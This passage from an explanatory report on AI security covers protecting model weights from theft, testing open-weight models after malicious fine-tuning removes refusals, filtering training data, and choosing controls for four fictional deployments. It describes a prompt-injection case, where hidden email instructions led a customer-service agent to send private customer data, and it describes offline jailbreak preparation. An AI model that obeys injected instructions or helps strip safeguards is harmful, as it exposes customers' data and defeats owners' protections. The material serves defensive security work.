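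Strong protection against one route to the weights doesn't make up for weak protection against another. For example, guarding the main copy achieves little if a researcher has left a second copy on a less secure server.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it demands |
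|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, two-step login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff can't read or copy the weights directly; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware; four independent layers |
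| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, except in live service; eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 upwards, the measures increasingly affect how employees work. For example, RAND's SL3 would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. Some experts wanted to reduce the number of people who have any access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

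RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed completely on the highest two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore a better guide to stopping criminals than to stopping governments.

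### Why a cap on outgoing data works

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One of them caps how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this cap as more unusual and experimental than the other controls.

The cap works because the weights are such a large file. The time needed to move them out is

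T = S / b

where S is the size of the file in bits and b is the number of bits per second that the cap allows. A terabyte is eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, it leaves in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte of weights. A model often still performs decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises owners to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the size of the full file.

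| Cap on outgoing data | One terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 50 researchers with 1 gigabyte a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The last two rows apply examples that RAND gives for SL3. The monthly quota is much looser than it looks, because 50 researchers could together export 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. RAND suggests keeping total output below about 1%. All 50 are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker who took over ten of their accounts could export 100 gigabytes in ten months.

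The methods that defeat a query limit don't work against a cap on all outgoing data. Opening more accounts doesn't help because the cap covers data sent from any account, and a thief who practises on a surrogate model still has to move the file containing the weights. The cap can also be low, unlike a total limit on a public chatbot, because computers used for storage or research have little reason to send out large amounts of data.

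The computers that answer those customers are harder to protect. If they produce 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, they send out 400 kilobytes a second. A cap on outgoing data that allows this would also let a terabyte out in 29 days. RAND suggests giving outsiders an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output. A thief would then have to disguise the weights as answers or break the interface.

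The delay also has to be long enough for someone to notice the theft. Anthropic says its security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. It expects to lower its bandwidth limits over time but doesn't publish them. RAND notes that most advanced groups that break into networks, such as state hackers, go undetected for years, so even 93 days could be too short.

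Some thefts avoid the cap. An employee could carry the weights out on a disk, which is why RAND's higher security levels also require guards and searches for unauthorised devices. Distillation avoids the cap too, because whoever copies the model uses answers that the owner intended to send.

### What the cap costs staff

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on output. Some called the limits incredibly useful and said they hardly affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

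How much an export cap restricts researchers depends on where they analyse their results. In LLaMA 7B, a hidden state for one token contains 4,096 numbers and takes up about eight kilobytes at two bytes per number. Under a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, a researcher could export only about 49 hidden states an hour. The same cap would barely affect a researcher who analysed them inside the secure environment and exported a chart.

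But moving the analysis inside takes work. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives the user full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. Engineers would have to adapt the software or use it in an isolated room. The owner also has to make exceptions to the transfer limit, because copying a terabyte to a new data centre at one megabit per second would take three months. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each such copy.

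Anthropic has a similar rule for access to the weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security and related tasks. As a side benefit, introducing the cap forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

### Weight security in 2026

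Anthropic designed its 2025 protections to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, and employees who lack access to systems that process the weights. The protections weren't meant to stop state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who have that access or can request it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections.

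The policy recommends that the whole industry strengthen security as models become more dangerous. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, its owner would probably need security similar to RAND's SL4. Anthropic recommends the same for models that could automate the work of large research teams. But it doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own, because it argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

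In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, would be feasible within one or two years. It postponed the first phase of its more ambitious security research from May to September to work on many smaller improvements, most of which it aims to finish by July 2027. These may come too late, because according to the roadmap, Anthropic's models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027.

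Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security, so outsiders have to guess how they compare. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker estimates that most leading companies are between completing SL2 and being solidly at SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If that is right, these companies can stop many criminals but not a determined state.

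*Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, describes work to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. It says company security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development. It adds that most leading Chinese models are openly published, so nobody needs to steal them.

### Why companies publish weights anyway

Publishing a model has large benefits. Training one is too expensive for most universities and small companies, but many of them can afford to study or adapt a published one. Outside researchers can find and fix a published model's flaws, and publication reduces a few companies' control over the technology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists transparency, research and wider access among the benefits, even though the paper is about the risks.

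Much of what is publicly known about attacks also comes from open models, such as those in McKenzie and colleagues' filtered chatbot, but attackers can use the same models as stand-ins for the systems they want to attack.

Before publishing a model's weights, a company can test what an attacker could modify the model to do. Measuring how often the original model refuses harmful requests isn't enough, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

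### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI did such a test before it released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, who can't train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, which has a model try out answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and its general abilities remained intact. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and the other in hacking.

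The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It was still worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

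The hacking version hardly improved. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused the hacking exercises, and browsing rarely helped. Neither version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level exercises. An attacker can make that many attempts offline, for example while looking for flaws in public software, but so many failures on somebody else's live network would probably reveal the attack.

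OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the misused versions didn't reach "High" capability. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI then released the model.

The test was much more demanding than counting refusals, but it may still have underestimated what attackers could do. Wallace and colleagues had only a small amount of specialist data and gave the model fairly simple tools. Attackers can also keep improving a published model with methods that nobody had when it was tested, and OpenAI can't recall the model if they succeed.

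### Added risk and total risk

OpenAI also considered how much risk gpt-oss would add beyond that of models people could already download. An attacker who can already get an equally capable model gains little from another. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored as well as the released gpt-oss, or nearly so. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing it might add slightly to what attackers could do in biology.

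"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared a specially trained version of gpt-oss with other open models that had received no such training. The comparison underestimated what attackers could already do with those other models, so releasing gpt-oss probably increased risk by less than it suggests.

This argument can justify one release after another until the total risk is high. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say companies should also consider the absolute risk. A company could therefore set a capability level above which it won't publish a model, whatever its competitors have released.

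Open models limit what a company gains by guarding its weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models are six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a stolen model gives the thief an advantage for about that long, until similar abilities are free to download. Good security may then delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year, unless the developers of open models also find ways to withhold it.

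### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One way to keep a model from having an ability is never to teach it. Most safety training happens after a model has learned from a large collection of text, and it tends to hide what the model knows rather than remove it. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training usually undoes such safeguards within a few hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

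They instead removed text related to biological threats before training began. A program searched every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and sent any document with at least two of them to a small classifier, which judged whether the text should be removed. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two of the words, so the classifier read only the rest and used 0.83% as much computation as training the language model.

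They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

To avoid working with dangerous information, the researchers tested the models on a public set of questions about related but mostly harmless biology. The original questions were too easy to guess because the longest of the four answers was correct 46% of the time. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a harder test in which the model never saw the options together. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

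The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, Circuit Breakers, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It quickly failed even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge.

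Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. One such attack took 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. The attacker that OpenAI imagined could spend 10,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The relatively harmless questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous information would require rarer expertise to collect. It is unknown how much of that information an attacker would need.

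### How much text to remove

OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering training data. For gpt-oss, it reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After both models received the same training to reduce refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

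The two results don't necessarily conflict. Halving a collection can still leave many documents that state the same fact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything that matched their word list. Gpt-oss is also much larger and more capable than their model, and may infer some facts missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it answered half of the original questions correctly, so their results may not hold for the strongest models.

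Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text didn't reliably protect a model against later training. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can learn to be abusive, or to comply with harmful requests, from almost anything.

### When the attacker supplies the knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question.

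Adding Circuit Breakers made the models much worse at using the supplied text, so the two methods protected against different attacks. But when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the text, every combination of defences failed.

This matters less if the text contains the whole answer, because an attacker who has found it hardly needs the model. It matters more if the attacker needs help combining many papers, which the test didn't measure. An agent that can search the web may also find the papers itself.

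This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter its model and give vetted users access to a separate database of sensitive research. Approved biologists could then use the missing knowledge without the company training a second model.

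## Choosing controls for four deployments

Several organisations publish guidance on choosing AI security controls. Most of it starts with the threats a system faces, but only some of it considers what the controls cost.

### How OWASP chooses controls

OWASP begins by asking who trains the model, who runs it, whether it makes decisions that someone would want to change, and whether it can trigger actions. Each answer adds threats or rules them out. For example, a company whose training data isn't sensitive doesn't have to stop outsiders from extracting it. The guide mentions many cases where people protected against threats that didn't matter.

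The organisation then estimates how likely each remaining threat is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood depends partly on the attackers' access, budget and motive. For example, a patient usually gains nothing by fooling a model that diagnoses skin disease from photos, but might paint on a rash if the diagnosis could support a compensation claim against a restaurant.

Next, the organisation works out which threats are its own responsibility and which are a supplier's. If a supplier won't explain its protections, the organisation can accept the risk, add its own protections or avoid that supplier.

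The organisation chooses controls only after this. OWASP advises weighing the cost of each control against its effectiveness and the size of the risk, and starting with the highest risks and the cheapest controls. It warns that many controls are expensive and that changes to a model's training can have unintended side effects. The organisation has done enough when it can accept, transfer or avoid every remaining risk. It can also remove an AI component it doesn't need, along with all the AI risks that component brings.

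### Lists without costs

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers a general guide and a tool that suggests controls based on the user's answers. One chapter, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, ranks controls by how much risk they could reduce, using a weighted sum of the threats each one counters. RAND calls this ranking a starting point, because organisations differ in the threats they face and the controls they already have.

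The sum leaves out cost, which could change the order. In RAND's *Operate* table for AI in an organisation's internal products, regular auditing of a model's use counters 17 threats and a limit on requests counters three. If every threat has the same weight, auditing scores 17 and the limit scores 3. Suppose auditing takes $160,000 of staff time a year and the limit costs $2,000. Auditing then scores 0.1 per $1,000 and the limit scores 1.5, so the limit should come first.

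For AI in external products, one measure against model theft is to replace the deployed model with a less capable one. This would make theft less harmful, but every customer would lose the better model. The list for these products also includes measures that customers would hardly notice, such as giving each application its own access token.

RAND also recommends request limits only against overload and excessive use, whereas OWASP recommends them mainly to slow down attackers' experiments. The purpose affects where an organisation should set the limit, because one that keeps the servers running may be far too high to hinder an attacker who needs 1,000 queries.

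MITRE matches controls to the attacks they counter. Each entry describes a control, the project stages where it applies, and whether it is technical or a matter of policy, but not its cost. Some entries also mention where a control stops working. According to the entry on query limits, they may not help against attacks that need few requests or run on an offline model. In *SAFE-AI* (2025), Kressel, Perrella and colleagues recommend matching controls to the level of risk.

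NIST's 2025 report considers how security controls can weaken a model's other good qualities. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports NIST's finding that models optimised for accuracy tend to be less robust against attack and less fair. Slides by Vassilev describe a similar conflict between robustness and explainability. Organisations have to decide which qualities matter most for their system and its use. They can weigh accuracy against robustness with a break-even calculation, like the one for a fraud detector.

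### What EU law adds

According to OWASP, the EU's AI Act focuses more on outcomes than on particular controls. Organisations must be able to show that they have reduced the risks sufficiently, and must document their risk assessment, the controls they chose, their reasons and the evidence that the controls work. A bank that decides against adversarial training should therefore keep a record of the calculation behind that decision.

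OWASP adds that Article 12 of the Act and Article 28 of DORA, the EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, call for organisations to keep records for several years. This makes logging more expensive than it first appears. A hospital or bank has to store the records and protect them, since they can contain personal data.

### When a rate limit is suitable

OWASP treats rate limits as a primary control against many attacks, but not for every system. In medical imaging and other work that people supervise, the pace of the work already limits the number of requests. Other systems may not tolerate a limit, including emergency dispatch, real-time fraud checks, medical triage, and security monitoring that has to examine all traffic.

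When a model's supplier can't set a sensible limit but the organisation using the model can, the two should document who is responsible. Whoever sets the limit should base it on normal use and log any breach as a possible attack.

A system that has to answer every request can still track how many come from each source. If an emergency service suddenly receives ten times its usual number of requests from one source, the software can alert staff and keep answering.

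### Four deployments compared

The table applies this reasoning to four fictional deployments. The hospital, the bank and the online shop run their models on their own servers. The shop built its chatbot, which answers customers' questions, from an open model. In the last row, a company offers a model for anyone to download.

| Deployment | Who can query it | Can an attacker get a copy or close substitute? | Cost of a wrongly blocked request | Cheap control to start with | What would justify adversarial training |
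|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital imaging model | Staff | Possibly, through the supplier | A slower diagnosis, which can be serious in an emergency | Staff logins, with alerts for unusual use | Images from people who profit from a wrong result |
| Card-fraud filter | Anyone with a card or its details | With difficulty, unless many banks use the same product | An annoyed customer, perhaps a lost sale | Hidden scores and a limit on declined payments | Enough attacks that get past identity checks |
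| Shop's chatbot | Anyone | Yes, the open model | A rephrased question or a phone call | Limits on what it can see and do | A need to act on text from strangers |
| Downloadable model | Anyone, without limit | Yes, the model itself | None for the publisher, which can't block requests | Withholding models close to those in private use, and signing the files | Use in products that attackers want to fool |

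### The hospital imaging model

The hospital's attackers are mostly people who already have access or have stolen a staff member's password. OWASP notes that a medical device may not need its own access control if people must be physically present to use it. A model on the hospital's network does need logins, but the hospital probably already has a login system, so extending it to the model costs little.

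An alert for unusual volume is also cheap. Suppose a scanner produces six scans an hour and the hospital sets the alert at 12. An attacker who needs 1,000 queries would have to spread them over more than 83 hours to stay below the alert, and staff would probably notice the extra scans. The hospital shouldn't refuse requests above that rate, because a serious road accident could also double the number of scans. If a scan doesn't reach the model, a radiologist can read it unaided, but this takes longer, and the delay is more dangerous if the hospital uses the model to decide which patients to treat first.

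The attacker may be able to get a copy of the model elsewhere, since the supplier probably sells it to other hospitals. Suppliers can also accidentally leave copies unprotected. MITRE describes a 2023 investigation by the security company Trend Micro, which found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet. They contained over 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download without logging in. Asking the supplier how it protects the model would cost the hospital almost nothing.

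Adversarial training would be hard to justify, because patients have little reason to attack the model. If the hospital makes 50,000 scans a year and the training lowers accuracy by two percentage points, the model makes 1,000 more mistakes a year. If a successful attack did the same harm as an ordinary mistake, the training would have to prevent more than 1,000 successful attacks a year to be worthwhile. If an attack did ten times the harm, the training would still have to prevent more than 100.

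That changes if the hospital lets patients upload their own photos and an insurer pays claims based on the result. Patients then control the image and can profit from a wrong answer. The hospital should first consider having a doctor examine anyone who makes a large claim. It should harden the model only if these exams would be too expensive or miss too much fraud.

### The bank's card-fraud filter

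The bank's fraud filter checks every card payment, so fraudsters with stolen card details can test it by trying to buy things. Building a substitute filter to practise on is harder because they lack the bank's records of past payments. It becomes easier if many banks buy the same filter, since fraudsters can then practise on whichever bank watches least closely.

The bank can start by telling shops only whether it approved a payment, without the score or the reason. Fraudsters then learn much less from each attempt, and most shops don't need the score.

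A limit on all requests to the filter would delay shoppers on the busiest day of the year, but the bank can limit declined payments on each card without slowing anyone else. If it blocks a card after five declines, a fraudster who needs 300 test purchases, half of them declined, uses up 30 cards. This won't stop an organised gang with thousands of stolen cards, but it makes testing more expensive and easier to notice.

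The harm from a wrong decline depends on how the bank handles it. If the bank asks the customer to confirm the payment in its app, an honest customer loses half a minute. If the bank refuses the payment, the customer may pay with another bank's card and keep using it. The confirmation step also reduces the harm from the extra mistakes that adversarial training causes, because some of them then lead only to a short delay. It doesn't reduce the cost of payments that the filter wrongly approves.

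A stronger identity check comes next, but the bank shouldn't rely on a selfie. MITRE lists ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals for creating fake identity documents and matching deepfake videos. The bank could also add a second kind of fraud check. In another MITRE case, fraudsters fooled a phishing detector's logo-comparison model by altering the company logos on their pages, but other parts of the detector still caught the pages.

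After these steps, the bank can estimate how many attacks still reach the filter undetected and use the break-even inequality to decide whether to use adversarial training.

### The shop's chatbot

Anyone can talk to the shop's chatbot or download the open model behind it, so an attacker can prepare a jailbreak offline and use it on the first try. A limit on messages controls the cost of running the model but won't prevent this attack. Criminals also run up companies' bills by stealing their cloud passwords and selling access to their AI models. MITRE cites an estimate that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day for a single model.

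Since the shop can't prevent every jailbreak, it should first limit what a jailbroken chatbot can do. OWASP explains that stealing data through a chatbot requires three things: the attacker can get text into it, it can access sensitive data, and it can send the data out. Removing any one prevents the theft. The shop has to let strangers type messages, so it should restrict the other two. For example, its software could let the chatbot see only the logged-in customer's orders.

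MITRE describes an attack on a customer service agent that had all three. Researchers at the security company Zenity built the agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelling it on one the consulting firm McKinsey had created. It read incoming emails, looked up customers' records and sent emails. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it send them private customer data. Microsoft blocked the instructions they used, but others may still work. An agent that could email only the company's own staff would have been much less useful to the researchers.

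These restrictions have to be in the software around the model. If the shop only instructs the chatbot not to reveal other customers' orders, a jailbreak may override the instruction. NIST similarly recommends treating a model as an untrusted part of a system. But customers wait longer if an employee has to approve every refund, so the shop might let the chatbot make refunds below $20 by itself.

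The shop can add a screening classifier if it worries about offensive or dangerous answers. If customers send 100,000 messages a month and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, it blocks 400 legitimate messages. If half of those lead to a phone call that costs the shop $6, the mistakes cost $1,200 a month. The shop may decide it doesn't need the classifier. OWASP asks whether it is a problem if a user who wants an offensive answer gets one, or finds a dangerous recipe that other chatbots would also provide.

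That choice is harder to defend for a general chatbot such as Claude, which may be better than the alternatives at helping with a weapon. Its answers alone can then cause harm, so limiting its access to data isn't enough, and screening and vetting become more important.

Adversarial training makes sense for the shop only if the chatbot must act on text from strangers and nobody can check each action in time. The training would have to include an ongoing search for new attacks, since Nasr and colleagues broke models trained on fixed examples. If the shop rented a hosted model instead, it would have to rely on the supplier to do this training and could ask for the test results.

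### The downloadable model

A company loses most of its controls when it publishes a model, so it has to make its decisions beforehand. MITRE recommends limiting the release of models that resemble those in production. If the company also runs a private version, the published one may give attackers a nearly perfect surrogate for developing attacks on it. Withholding the model requires no computing, but outside researchers and customers lose the benefits of an open model. If the model could help someone make a weapon, the company should also test a maliciously retrained copy before publishing, which requires much more computing.

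Signing the files is cheaper. A digital signature lets users check that nobody has altered the model since the company released it. Tampering is a real danger on public download sites. In 2023 a security researcher created accounts in the names of real organisations on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. According to MITRE, employees mistook the accounts for official ones and asked to join, and the researcher could then access any models they uploaded and replace them with malicious versions. A publisher should therefore register its own name there as well. Signing doesn't stop a user from retraining the model for harmful purposes.

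Adversarial training keeps some of its value after publication because its effects are in the weights. It is most useful when other companies will build the model into products that attackers want to fool, such as malware detectors. If the training costs an extra $700,000 and 1,000 companies use the model, the cost is $700 per company. But the publisher pays the full amount and may earn nothing from a free model, so it might do the training only if customers pay for support or a large user shares the cost.

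### Moving the fraud filter onto phones

Suppose the bank moves its fraud filter into its phone app so that it can warn customers even when their connection is poor. Fraudsters can then install the app, extract the model and run their 300 test payments on it privately, without using up the 30 cards those tests used up before.

| Control | Filter on the bank's servers | Filter on customers' phones |
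|---|---|---|
| Hidden scores | First, because they cost almost nothing | Little use, since a fraudster can read the scores inside the model |
| Limit on declined payments | Second | Stops repeated failures, but not practice |
| Identity check | Third | Still works, so it moves up |
| Adversarial training | Last | More valuable, but not enough alone |
| Separate check on the server | Optional | First |

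Adversarial training becomes more valuable as attacks become more common. In the earlier fraud detector example, it prevented 19% of attacks by fraudsters with partial knowledge of the model, and it paid for itself when about one in 380 payments was an attack.

On a phone, nearly every attack might fool the ordinary filter and 54% might fool the hardened one, the rates Mądry and colleagues found when they attacked their image classifier with full access. With the same costs, the training would prevent 46% of attacks and pay for itself if about one payment in 920 were an attack. Fraudsters would probably also attack more often, because they could practice for free. The success rates could be quite different for payments than for images.

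Even so, more than half of the attacks would succeed, so the bank needs a check that fraudsters can't study on their phones. MITRE suggests running both models and the calculations that prepare their inputs in the cloud. The bank could have the phone warn the customer but make the final decision on a server, which also has data the phone lacks, such as how often other customers have reported the same shop.

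The server's check should use a different model from the phone's, just as Apple's second hash differs from its first, so the bank would have to train and maintain two filters. Putting one on phones is worth the expense only if the earlier warnings prevent enough fraud to cover it.
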